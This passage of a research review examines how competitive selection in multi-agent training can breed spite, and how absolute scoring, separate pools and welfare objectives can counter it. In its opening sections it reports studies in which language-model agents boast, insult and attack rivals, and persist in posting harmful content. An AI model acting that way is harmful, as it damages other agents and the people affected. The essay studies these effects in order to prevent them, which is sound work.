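|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding factual answers | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The competitive prompt also lowered accuracy on the factual task from 24% to 20% and the factuality score for persuasive essays from 0.50 to 0.26. The fair judge raised the essays' score to 0.36 but reduced accuracy on the factual task to 10%, so calmer debates did not always produce better work.

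Scores were lower with ten agents than with four, which is consistent with the prediction that individuals have less reason to harm rivals in larger groups. But the larger group included six additional models, which may have been less aggressive. Boasting was the most common response to the prompt, ahead of inflammatory language and attacks on opponents. Ma and colleagues did not train the models to compete, so their results show how existing models respond to an instruction. An agent could insult a rival because it has just read that only one can survive, without having any lasting desire to see the rival lose.

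Competition does not always reward harmful behaviour. In the tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten language-model agents chose content to post and could see one another's scores. The three agents that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, while the two that chose it most often came last. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. Agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after the platform had removed one of their posts, and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. This difference may partly arise because the agents that chose harmful content most often would also have had the most posts removed. Since the harm lay in the posts themselves and brought no advantage over rivals, the agents' persistence looks more like poor judgement or an existing tendency than a strategy for winning.

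### Whether a preference carries over

The reasoning gains in the SPIRAL and GameSmith experiments show that skills learned in competition can transfer to other tasks. But a reasoning benchmark has no other player to help or harm, so a model could become more spiteful and still get every answer right. These gains are therefore not evidence about the model's preferences.

Capture the Flag agents also kept much of their skill when the researchers removed the opposing team and had two copies of an agent cooperate to collect flags. Agents trained only in the competitive game scored an average of 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for agents trained on the cooperative variant. Agents selected for winning therefore still pursued flags when there was no one to beat. But without opponents, the test could not show whether they would give up flags to hold an opponent back.

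A test of preferences needs a choice between gaining points and making another agent lose them. *neuralFOMO* (2025) comes closer to this by having eight language models choose among four ways to allocate points to themselves and another model. Each model chooses first without competitive information, then after learning whether it is ahead or behind, and again after seeing the other model's choice. In some versions, the gap between the two payoffs grows as both rise, while in others it shrinks or stays the same.

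Such choices can reveal the weight λ that a model puts on another's payoff. Suppose one option gives the model 10 points and its peer 15, while another gives them 4 and 5. A model that maximizes only its own points takes the 10. A model with weight λ chooses the smaller payoffs if 4 + 5λ > 10 + 15λ, or λ < −0.6. When the gap is the same for every option, all options score equally under a purely relative objective, so even a small positive weight on its own points should lead the model to take the most. Repeating these choices with the ranking hidden, or with no future interaction, would help distinguish envy from a strategy for getting ahead.

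Such tests on existing models cannot show where a preference came from. A model might have learned envy from human text or from any of several stages of training. To attribute it to relative selection, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in how the developer selected them.

Human behaviour suggests that a motive can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of revenge, which reports that people in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again. Deterrence may explain why people evolved to retaliate, but it cannot be the purpose of retaliation in such a game. Macé and colleagues also note that a general desire to do serious harm to others is rare in people, while vengefulness is common. If trained agents followed the same pattern, we would expect spite towards particular rivals or in response to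 perceived wrongs more often than hostility to everyone.

Training can also leave harmful tendencies uncorrected because they never affect its results. Suppose agents cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone, the punishment never occurs, so training can't make it milder. The agents might react far too harshly to an accidental betrayal after training. Macé and colleagues offer this as an example of how punishment could become excessive in a new setting. It could also happen under absolute scoring, so removing relative selection would not be enough to prevent it.

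Motives other than spite might disappear or change when training ends. Redwood Research says it is unclear what an agent that wants reward would do once there is no reward to earn. It might fall back on other motives or act as though training were still going on. An agent that wanted to outrank others might be harmless without a ranking but behave aggressively when a user introduced one. A spiteful agent would have a reason to harm others whether or not there was a ranking.

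No published study appears to compare relative with absolute selection in a population while keeping everything else the same. In a negotiation experiment, Liao and colleagues varied the weight on the other player's points in the training reward, but they trained a single model against itself, so there was no population to select from. A direct test could use a general-sum game in which agents can give up points to harm others, and train two populations that start from identical networks. Researchers would select agents in one population by their scores relative to those of the agents they play, and in the other by scores that no competitor can affect. They would count harmful acts during training, then test the agents in new games where harming another player brings neither points nor rank.

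## Absolute scores and separate ranking pools

Competitors can still affect an agent's score when it is scored only on its own points. If a developer fills a population's limited places with the highest scorers, this can reward agents for lowering their opponents' points, for example by tagging them in Harvest.

Macé and colleagues warn against a scheme that keeps the agent with the highest fitness, but that fitness could be the agent's own points. Their advice to select on absolute performance therefore works only if the developer also changes what the points are compared with. If they are compared with the average of the other agents' points, each opponent's payoff still has a weight of −1/(N − 1), as in Schaffer's model.

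Population size is only a rough guide to this incentive. Oesterheld points out that if only two entries in a tournament have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their games against each other are effectively zero-sum, however many others take part.

### Selection without rivals

The simplest remedy is to drop the outer loop. Each agent takes gradient steps on its own payoff and stays in the population whatever the others earn, so lowering their scores doesn't help it stay. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, a paper on DeepMind's collection of more than 50 multi-agent games, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained their self-interested baseline agents this way for a billion steps each. But without the outer loop, nothing corrects a bad learning rate during training or replaces an agent that has stopped improving. Agapiou and colleagues tuned such settings separately,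 on a limited set of games.

A developer who wants to keep selection could set a fixed minimum score, say 50 points, and remove every agent that scores less. Survival then depends only on an agent's own score, but if copies of the survivors replace the removed agents, agents again have an incentive to harm their rivals. In a population of 30, an agent that pushes one rival below the minimum has a 1 in 29 chance of being copied to replace it.

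The harm may not even affect whether the agent causing it passes. An agent that averages 60 can give up 10 points and still pass, because points above the passing score don't count. To remove the incentive, the developer would have to fill vacancies from outside the population, for example with new networks, and would lose the learning that copies inherit.

A bar also encourages risk-taking. An agent that always scores 45 fails every time, while one that scores 0 or 60 with equal probability passes half the time, even though it averages only 30.

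When each agent is compared only with its own past, no agent loses its place in the population to another. The developer changes an agent's settings, trains it for a while, and restores the earlier version if the new one scores lower. Both versions have to play the same opponents, because an agent can improve and still score lower if its opponents have improved more. This requires extra evaluation, and a good setting found for one agent never spreads to the others.

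### Fixed panels and Melting Pot

Developers can rank agents and copy the best ones even if each agent plays only a fixed panel of opponents and never the other agents in the population. Copies of the highest scorers replace the lowest scorers. An agent can still harm panel members, but they do not compete with it for a place in the population.

In Melting Pot, researchers train a group of agents, called the focal population, on a known game and then test it alongside bots it did not encounter in training. The focal agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. The main score, focal per-capita return, is the focal agents' average payoff. As an objective, it puts a weight of 1 on other focal agents' payoffs and 0 on the bots' payoffs. With a single focal agent, it is the absolute objective.

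A weight of 0 means that harm to the bots does not lower the score. In the game Allelopathic Harvest, players collect berries and can zap one another with a beam. A player zapped twice within 50 steps loses 10 points and leaves the game for 25 steps. If a focal agent does this to a bot, the agent's score changes only if the zapping affects the agent's own berry collection.

Agapiou and colleagues did not use the total payoff of all players as the main score because it is always zero in zero-sum games. They suggested the bots' average payoff as a secondary measure, since harm to the bots may indicate how the agents would affect people. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the original version of Melting Pot, had made the same suggestion.

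*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used this method. In the final phase, 23 teams submitted agents for four games, and the organisers tested them in 51 scenarios with hidden bots. They ranked the teams by focal per-capita return, and eight teams beat the best baseline. The teams competed for prizes, but their agents never played each other, so no team could improve its rank by sabotaging another. To discourage harm to the bots, the organisers relied on choosing only scenarios where agents could achieve their own goals while also promoting the total welfare of all players.

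Agents can also score well on a fixed panel without the general skill it is meant to test. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the contest with a statistical model that estimated each entry's cooperative abilities and how well the entry did when a scenario required none of them. The highest-scoring entries stood out most on the second estimate, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winning team had written its agents' behaviour by hand for each game.

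Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have exploited scenarios that did not reward cooperation. Their evidence is indirect, because few scenarios tested some of the abilities and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly. But the risk would be greater in population-based training, where the same panel might be used to evaluate agents hundreds of times. Agents can also stop learning from a panel once they have mastered it.

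A later contest used a panel first and then direct competition. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 competition in which 25 teams built agents around the same small language model. The agents haggled over prices, organised strikes and negotiated alliances in text. In the first round they played with the organisers' characters in new scenarios. The organisers converted the results to Elo ratings because raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable. Using Elo created no incentive for sabotage in this round because the entries did not play one another.

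The top five or six entries (the paper gives both numbers) then played one another for the final ranking. If the organisers had compared average points among five finalists, each would have had a weight of −¼ on every other finalist's payoff. Harmful behaviour cannot spread through a single final among finished agents, but a training process that repeated such finals could select for it. The winner had placed fourth in the first round, so the two methods can favour different agents.

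### Two pools that rank separately

Oesterheld's two separately ranked pools let the entries serve as one another's opponents. The organisers randomly assign entries to pools A and B, and every entry in A plays every entry in B. They then rank the entries within each pool by their points against the other pool.

He compares this to a problem in peer review. Someone who reviews papers for a conference may also have submitted one, and can improve its chances by giving a rival's paper a low score. Conferences can prevent this by not assigning reviewers papers that compete with theirs.

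The main drawback is that each entry meets fewer opponents. With 40 entries, a round robin gives each one 39 opponents. Oesterheld says the split leaves 19, but an even split leaves 20. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points in an entry's score across opponents. The last column shows the effect of later merging the two rankings.

| | Round robin | Two pools | Two pools, merged ranking |
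|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents per entry | 39 | 20 | 20 |
| Total games | 780 | 400 | 400 |
| Standard error of an entry's average | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Weight on an opponent's points | −1/39 | 0 | −1/39 |

The split makes the standard error about 40% larger. Playing each game twice would take about as much compute as the round robin and reduce the effect of luck within games, but it would not add opponents. With 400 entries, the standard errors would be 0.5 for the round robin and 0.7 for the split, so the split would reduce accuracy less. It would also be less necessary, because the weight in a round robin would be only −1/399.

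Organisers might try to recover the missing opponents by redrawing the pools several times and adding up each entry's ranks. This would restore the incentive to harm opponents, because an entry that lowers an opponent's rank in one draw also lowers that opponent's place in the final table.

The split produces two winners, and observers may declare the one with more points the real champion. If entrants expect this to bring prestige, they again have a reason to harm their opponents. A merged ranking gives each opponent's score the full weight of −1/39, because every point an entry takes from an opponent lowers the average of the other 39. Comparing the two winners is also unreliable when there are few entries, since they faced different opponents.

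Organisers can make merging harder by publishing less, such as only how far each entry finished behind the winner of its group. But Oesterheld notes that similar entries in both groups could reveal the scores. Suppose each group includes a program that always defects, and it finishes 30 points behind the winner in group A and 50 behind in group B. If it earned about the same in both, B's winner scored about 20 points more than A's.

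Publishing only the rankings would prevent this calculation, but readers could no longer tell a close second place from a distant one. Hiding the scores might also encourage risky strategies, because a close second would earn less recognition. If the organisers release the programs, anyone can run a full round robin.

### Separate pools in population-based training

Oesterheld designed the split for finished programs, but population-based training repeatedly copies and changes its agents. Suppose a developer divides 30 agents into two pools of 15, has every agent play all 15 in the other pool, and allows copying only within a pool. Any two agents compared for copying will never have played each other, so Morgan and Steiglitz's α, the weight on the pair's own game, is 0.

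The agents could still affect their rivals indirectly, because their opponents learn. An agent in A might provoke those in B into fighting harder, which would lower the score of every agent in A. The provoking agent would gain only if it coped with the fighting better than the rest of its pool. This incentive is probably weak, and it does not exist in a tournament between fixed programs.

Copying between pools can bring back the original incentive. When the developer compares an agent in A with one in B, each has played 1 of its 15 games against the other, so α for that pair is 1/15. If a fraction p of all comparisons are between pools, the average α is p/15. For example, if one comparison in ten is between pools, the average α is 1/150. If each agent is instead compared with a random member of the whole population, 15 of its 29 possible partners are in the other pool, so the average α is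 1/29, the same as without the split.

The developer could instead copy A's best agent into B at fixed intervals, replacing a randomly chosen agent without comparing scores. An agent in A would not improve its chance of being chosen by harming agents in B. But once B contained a copy of that agent, the original could help the copy by harming its rivals. Random harm would not help, because it would affect the copy as often as any other agent in B. Selection would favour harm only if agents treated their own copies differently from others, which is the kin discrimination that Patel and colleagues require for biological spite.

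Keeping the pools fully separate avoids this, but each pool must then make every discovery independently. The pools may also settle into opposite roles, as in the two-population version of the Hawk–Dove game. If most agents in B play Dove, selection in A favours Hawks, even though nobody compares them with the Doves they play. If a developer then released many copies of A's best agent, the copies would be Hawks that fight each other.

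A developer who wants only one agent has to choose between the pools at the end of training. Choosing by the scores from games between the pools merges the rankings again. A single comparison at the end cannot spread harmful behaviour through copying, but an agent that expected the comparison and wanted to be chosen could deliberately harm its opponents. Telling agents that the pools are separate would not help if they still expected a later comparison.

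The developer could avoid this by testing the two finalists against a new panel that neither has met. Another method, which requires less testing, is to toss a coin to choose a pool and take its best agent. No agent can then improve its chances by harming the other pool, but the developer may not get the better finalist.

### Harm that pays in points

None of these methods removes the incentive to harm others when doing so earns an agent more points. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) showed how this happens when agents compete for scarce resources. Two agents were trained on a game called Gathering, in which each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a delay. A player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Hits don't directly change either player's score.

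Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own points, with no selection between agents. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out, and trained agents in each version for 40 million steps. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

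The researchers then matched aggressive and peaceful agents against each other. Most of the versions that posed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. In these, each agent earned more by being aggressive, whatever the other did, but two peaceful agents earned more than two aggressive ones.

Agents that gave more weight to future points were more aggressive, because removing a rival takes time and yields extra apples only later. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents did not learn to attack. Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a moving opponent. More capable agents may therefore do more harm under the same absolute objective.

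Because scarcity affects this behaviour, testing agents with plentiful apples could distinguish it from spite. Suppose that an attack takes 5 steps and removes the rival for 25. If apples are so plentiful that each player collects one every 10 steps regardless of the other, the attacker loses 0.5 apples and the rival loses 2.5. An agent with an absolute objective should not attack, but one with a weight below −0.2 on the rival's payoff should.

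Suppose instead that apples are scarce, and the players share one apple every 10 steps. The attacker loses 0.25 apples while aiming but gains 1.25 from having the field to itself for 25 steps, so an agent with an absolute objective should now attack too. Aggression is therefore weak evidence of spite when apples are scarce and much stronger evidence when they are plentiful, provided that the agent has had time to learn that attacking doesn't get it more apples when they are plentiful.

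*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also uses Gathering, with language models writing the players' policies. The players choose between sharing apples and attacking rivals to monopolise them. The paper evaluates the results using four social measures, which reflect when players collect apples and how long they stay in the game. An agent's own score would not show whether it got its apples by gathering efficiently or by removing its rivals.

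## Selecting on group welfare

When agents are selected on their own scores, selection favours attacking others whenever the attacker profits. If an agent's fitness is its group's total score, every point its victim loses also lowers its own fitness. A tag in Harvest lowers the group's total by 51 points, 50 of them lost by the victim. Both players' fitness falls by the same amount, so the tagger gains no fitness advantage over its victim.

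A developer can use the group total as the training reward, as in OpenAI Five's teams at full team spirit. The total can also be the fitness of whole agents or of one part of each agent, or the criterion for choosing which opponents an agent trains against.

### Why individual selection fails in Cleanup

Cleanup, the second game that Wang and colleagues used, shows the problem with selecting on individual points. As in Harvest, five players collect apples worth 1 point each. Waste builds up in a separate body of water, which slows the growth of apples and eventually stops it. Each 1,000-step episode begins with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so somebody has to leave the field and clean, which earns no points.

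Suppose that cleaning makes a player miss 2 apples but adds 5 to the field, and that the five players share the new apples equally. The group has a net gain of 3 apples, but the cleaner has a net loss of 1 while every other player gains 1. If all five players clean, each has a net gain of 3 apples, compared with none if they all free ride.

Under random matching, cleaners and free riders are equally likely to have cleaners as co-players, so they benefit equally from other players' work. Only cleaners give up apples, so selection on individual points removes them. Cleaning can survive if cleaners tend to meet one another. Let r be the probability that a cleaner's co-player also cleans minus the probability that a free rider's co-player cleans. Random matching makes r practically zero. A cleaner gets 1 point from its own work and, on average, 4r more than a free rider gets from the other four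 players. Selection therefore favors cleaning if 1 + 4r > 2, or r > ¼.

### A shared reward network

Wang and colleagues' solution borrows from multi-level selection, the theory that selection can act on individuals within groups and on whole groups at the same time. They divided each agent into a policy network, which chooses actions, and a small reward network, which supplies the social reward. The two parts evolved in separate populations:

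1. The program draws five policies at random from a population of 50 and a single reward network from another population. All five players use that reward network for the episode.
2. During play, the program keeps a fading tally of each player's points. At every step it shrinks the tally by 2.5% and adds any new points, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps.
3. The reward network converts the five tallies, with the player's own always listed first, into one number. The program adds this number to the player's points to get its training reward.
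4. Gradient steps train each policy on that training reward.
5. After the episode, each policy's fitness moves a thousandth of the way towards the points its player earned. The reward network's fitness moves a thousandth of the way towards the total for all five players.
6. After a burn-in period, policies compete for copying with other policies, and reward networks with other reward networks.

The reward network has only 14 parameters. Mutation adds or subtracts 0.1, so a weight can change sign, unlike the weights in Capture the Flag.

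This arrangement removes the incentive for spite among reward networks. No two of them take part in the same episode, so neither can gain by lowering the other's score. In Morgan and Steiglitz's terms, α is 0. The policies still compete on their own points with the agents they play, so tagging still gives them a tiny advantage in a population of 50, which the social reward has to outweigh.

### What the reward networks achieved

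Wang and colleagues compared shared reward networks with private ones, which evolved according to each agent's own points. They also tried matching agents by cooperativeness, so that cooperators played with other cooperators. In Cleanup, they ranked agents by the number of steps each had spent cleaning in the last episode. In Harvest, they compared each agent's points with its group's average and treated a relatively low score as a sign of cooperation.

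| Reward network | Matching | Group total in Cleanup | Group total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | Same as above | Same as above |
| Private | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Private | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As high as with private networks and matching | As high as with private networks and matching |

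Players in Harvest get a total of 400 if they all pick apples as fast as they can and exhaust the supply. Shared networks also did as well as a hand-designed aversion to inequality from earlier work by Hughes and colleagues.

Matching alone achieved nothing, probably because gradient learning on their own points taught all the agents to stop cleaning, which left no cleaners to match with each other. A reward network can give agents an immediate reward for cleaning. Wang and colleagues argue that it turns the results used for selection, which are gathered over many episodes, into a signal an agent can learn from right away.

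Matching also needs a reliable measure of cooperation, which few games provide. The Harvest measure does discourage harm. A tag leaves the tagger 9.2 points higher relative to its group's average, so the tagger will tend to meet less cooperative players next time. But the measure also makes the victim look generous, and it does not distinguish an agent that holds back from one that is bad at finding apples.

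The shared networks were also selected on the group total, so comparing them with the private networks does not isolate the effect of sharing. Selecting a shared network on individual points would not separate the two factors, because the average score of five players sharing a network is a fifth of their total, and the same networks would be favoured. But Wang and colleagues could have selected private networks on the group total, and without that test we cannot tell whether sharing was necessary.

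The reward networks also depended on accurate information about every player's points. When the networks used players' expected future points instead of recent ones, results were generally worse and less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict those points well. The evolved weights differed between games. In Cleanup one of the two final weights was close to zero, while in Harvest both were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to stop players from overpicking, so a developer might not have guessed the right weights in advance.

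### Rewards weighted by relatedness

Players with the same reward network resemble relatives that share a gene. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) builds relatedness into the training reward. Each agent has a genotype, a sequence of numbers, and the similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genotypes match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times each other agent's payoff, so h serves as the weight λ.

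They tested this with 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants each. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. They could recognise their opponents but could not see their genotypes, and learned a separate action for each opponent. Agents learned to cooperate with opponents for whom h was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the weighted reward, they always defected.

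This kind of cooperation need not divide agents into teams. Suppose c/b is ½, and three agents have the genotypes 111111, 111100 and 001111. The first agent matches each of the others at four of six positions, so it cooperates with both and they cooperate with it. The other two match at only two positions, so they defect against each other.

In a second experiment, agents could not recognise their opponents and had to treat everyone alike. Eight communities each contained eight agents with identical genotypes. Cooperation was more common when agents had fewer connections outside their own community, because more of the benefit then went to relatives.

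The genotypes in these experiments were fixed labels, and no agent copied another. The results therefore show that learners respond to the weights, but not that selection would produce such weights. The weights also differ from biological relatedness, which subtracts the population's average similarity. Among all 64 genotypes, the average similarity is ½, so an agent puts a weight of ½ on a typical stranger. Hamilton's calculation would make that weight about zero and the weight on an agent with the opposite genotype −1. Leaving out the subtraction keeps every weight at zero or above, and adding it to match biology more closely would reintroduce spite.

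### Choosing opponents by welfare

Welfare can also guide training without entering any agent's reward. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which build a collection of policies in rounds. The program plays the existing policies against one another and records their average payoffs in a table. A rule called a meta-solver uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents. Each player then trains a new policy to earn as much as possible against that mixture, and the program adds it to the collection. Developers can use any meta-solver, including one that selects mixtures with high total payoffs.

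In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) extend PSRO so that the meta-solver can coordinate the players. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device draws a combination of strategies and privately sends each player its part, and no player can gain by deviating alone. Their example is two drivers at a junction. Suppose that a driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and each driver gets −10 in a crash. Without the device, the only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy has each go with probability 1/11. They then both wait 100 times out of 121, crash once in 121, and average 0 each. A traffic light that lets one driver go at random gives each an average of ½.

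The maximum-welfare correlated equilibrium meta-solver selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Each player still trains on its own payoff, so the meta-solver uses welfare only to choose among outcomes that no player would gain by leaving. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, so selecting on welfare makes no difference. It helps when players could settle on equilibria with either high or low total payoffs.

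Maximising total welfare also doesn't always give a single answer. At the junction, a light that always favours the same driver produces the same total as a fair one. Marris and colleagues add that training can stall at a mediocre equilibrium unless the meta-solver varies its choice among equally good ones. In their tests on small games, several meta-solvers based on a looser form of correlated equilibrium found the best total in Trade Comm, a trading game where both players receive the same payoff. Their method also reached the best total in Sheriff, where a smuggler and an inspector bargain over bribes. But the meta-solver that performed well most consistently spread its choices as widely as possible, so the benefit did not come only from aiming at welfare.

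Later work gives more direct support. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 16 meta-solvers on 12 games. In Sheriff, those that maximised total payoff or used a bargaining formula achieved significantly higher welfare than most others. Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, instead change how PSRO finds new policies. In each round, they steer exploration with a policy that imitates high-welfare behaviour. This can add good equilibria that would otherwise be unavailable to the meta-solver.

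Dropping the requirement of equilibrium allows higher total welfare but leaves at least one player with a reason to deviate. When *Configurable Mirror Descent* (2024) tuned its learning method for welfare in the game Battleship, the average total rose, but play no longer settled at an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026), welfare rose from 0.4 to 1.0 when the solution could let a player gain up to 0.1 by deviating.

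*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) describes another way to get a higher total, by adding threats. The method lists promising policies in order of welfare, then uses self-play to check whether the players could make deviation unprofitable by punishing it. It can miss the best solution if that is not on the list. Its cooperation also depends on punishments that may never occur in training, a situation Macé and colleagues warn about.

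### A learner that weighs the total against equality

A single agent can adopt a welfare objective even if its partner is selfish. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) studies two players who meet repeatedly and learn by trying small changes to their strategies. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. A selfish learner keeps any change that raises its own payoff.

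Their alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, has two goals. With probability ω the learner keeps the change only if it raises the total payoff, and otherwise only if it narrows the gap between the two payoffs. The probability depends on the current gap:

ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ at 0.1, the learner aims for a higher total 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only about 1% of the time when it is 0.3.

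McAvoy and colleagues simulated a game in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation when both learners were selfish, but most did when one was a team learner. If both players started by always defecting, their payoffs were equal, so the team learner tried to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. Once it became more likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated, the selfish partner could earn more by cooperating too.

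A learner that optimized only total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. One that optimized only equality achieved equal but low payoffs.

They then let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning won when success depended on payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps. When it depended on payoffs after more than about 60, team learning took over, even when it started at one in a thousand. But in every game they studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as the team learner it was paired with. Team learning spread only because the model compared each rule's average payoff with the whole population's. If the loser of each match had copied the winner, as in Morgan and Steiglitz's model with α at 1, team learning could never have spread. So a developer who wants to keep team learners also has to choose carefully how payoffs are compared.

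The rule does not work in every game. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player also cooperates, even two team learners could settle on a poor outcome. Selfish learning could also survive in games where selfish pairs already reached the highest total payoff, even if they divided it unfairly.

Concern for equality can lead to payoff spite. Suppose a team learner earns 3 and its partner earns 5. If the learner is trying to narrow the gap, it will accept a change that leaves both with 2, even though it loses 1 point and its partner loses 3. It would also give up a lead of its own, so it does not always try to be ahead.

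People seem to make similar choices. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what it was. Whenever a participant's cooperation earned the program an extra cent, it also earned the participant a third of a cent. Cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against a generous program but stayed at about a third against one that always took the larger share, although the financial incentive was the same. McAvoy and colleagues attribute this to fairness, but giving up money to avoid helping someone who is ahead also fits the definition of payoff spite.

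### Free riders and noisy totals

Selecting whole agents on the group total works against free riders if the developer regularly forms new groups at random. In the Cleanup example, a free rider who plays with four cleaners earns 4 points and each cleaner earns 2, but they all receive the group's 12 points as their fitness. If groups never changed, selection could not favor these cleaners over the free rider. With random regrouping, the free rider's groups score on average 3 points less than they would with another cleaner in its place, which lowers its fitness.

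Wang and colleagues' system is more exposed to free-riding because it still selects policies on individual points. A policy that responded weakly to the social reward could pick apples while the others cleaned, and the outer loop would select it. Groups with shared networks nevertheless reached high totals, so the social reward must have outweighed this selection pressure throughout training. Having some players only pick apples may also be harmless. Wang and colleagues found that players' scores in Cleanup could be quite unequal even when the total was high, which may reflect a useful division of labour.

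A group total is also a noisy measure of any one player's performance. If five players' scores are independent and have the same standard deviation, the total has √5 times that standard deviation, so a developer needs five times as many episodes to detect the same improvement in one player's score from the total.

By the same arithmetic, a group total is a better basis for selecting something the whole group shares, such as a reward network, than for judging individuals. If a better network raises each of the five players' scores by the same amount, the total rises by five times that amount while its noise grows only by a factor of √5. The total is then about 2.2 times as sensitive to the improvement as one player's score. Moving the fitness a thousandth of the way towards each new result reduces the noise further, eventually by about as much as averaging 2,000 episodes.

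Agents can sometimes learn well with sparse communication, too. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) proves that agents can learn the best equilibrium while each sends only one bit per round. Under mild conditions, their cumulative welfare loss grows at most logarithmically with time, apart from small approximation errors. But one bit from every agent in every round is still much more frequent communication than one total per episode.

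### Sum, minimum or product

The way players' payoffs are combined can change which outcome is selected. Suppose two players can reach one of three outcomes and get nothing if they fail to agree.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 | **15** | 1 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 13 | 4 | **36** |

The sum is highest for A, the minimum for B and the product for C. If the developer halves all of player 1's points, perhaps by changing the units, the players' incentives stay the same, but all three aggregates are now highest for C. The selection therefore changes under the sum and the minimum but not under the product. Marris and colleagues note the same weakness in the maximum-welfare equilibrium, which can change when one player's payoffs are rescaled.

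*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which proposes a cooperative version of the board game Diplomacy as a test for language models, defines Nash welfare as a more general version of the product. Nash welfare multiplies the amounts by which each player's payoff exceeds a "disagreement point", such as what the player would get without a deal. The developer therefore has to choose these points, and the product is meaningful only if no player's payoff falls below that player's point.

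The paper also gives a useful test for an aggregate, which should rise whenever some players gain and nobody loses. The sum always passes. The product passes as long as every player is above the disagreement point, but if one player has gained nothing, it stays at zero whatever happens to the others. The minimum fails because it does not change when only players other than the worst-off gain. Some losses also leave it unchanged. In Harvest, a tag that took 50 points from the leader would not lower the minimum if the leader stayed ahead of the worst-off player and the tagger was not the worst-off player. A developer mainly worried about spite therefore has a reason to prefer the sum, which counts every loss, and to put the players' points on a comparable scale.

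### When more concern lowers everyone's payoff

Milchtaich's finding that altruism can leave everyone worse off is a more basic objection, because it applies even if all the players care equally about one another. An example of his about a public good shows how this happens. Many players each decide what fraction of their money to contribute, and an average contribution of y produces φ(y) of the good. Milchtaich gives the players a weight r on the good and 1 − r on their own payoff. If they contribute some but not all of their money in equilibrium, then

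φ′(y) = 1/r − 1,

where φ′(y) is how much more of the good an extra unit of contributions produces.

Suppose φ(y) = 1.5y + y², so that each extra contribution produces more than the last. With r at ⅓, the equilibrium contribution is 25%, and each player's payoff, φ(y) − y, is about 0.19. If r rises to ⅜, the equilibrium contribution falls to 8% and the payoff to about 0.05. The contribution falls because players who care more need a smaller return to make contributing worthwhile, and here the return is smaller when others contribute less.

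However, learners would be unlikely to stay at either equilibrium. If contributions rise slightly above it, contributing becomes more worthwhile and everyone wants to give more. If they fall slightly below it, everyone wants to give less. The equilibrium is therefore a tipping point, and greater concern lowers it, so learners can reach full contribution from a lower starting level. If players start by contributing 20%, then with r at ⅓ they are below the tipping point of 25%, and contributions fall to zero. With r at ⅜ they are above the tipping point of 8%, so contributions rise to 100% and each player's payoff rises to 1.5.

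One of Milchtaich's variations on rock-paper-scissors is harder to dismiss. Its equilibrium is neither stable nor clearly unstable, and each player's payoff falls from 0.069 to 0.038 as the weight λ on the other player's payoff rises from 0 to 0.4. The risk is greatest for a developer who chooses an intermediate weight and assumes it must help. Milchtaich proves that, with full altruism, any stable strategy in a symmetric game gives a higher total payoff than nearby strategies, although a very different strategy might do better.

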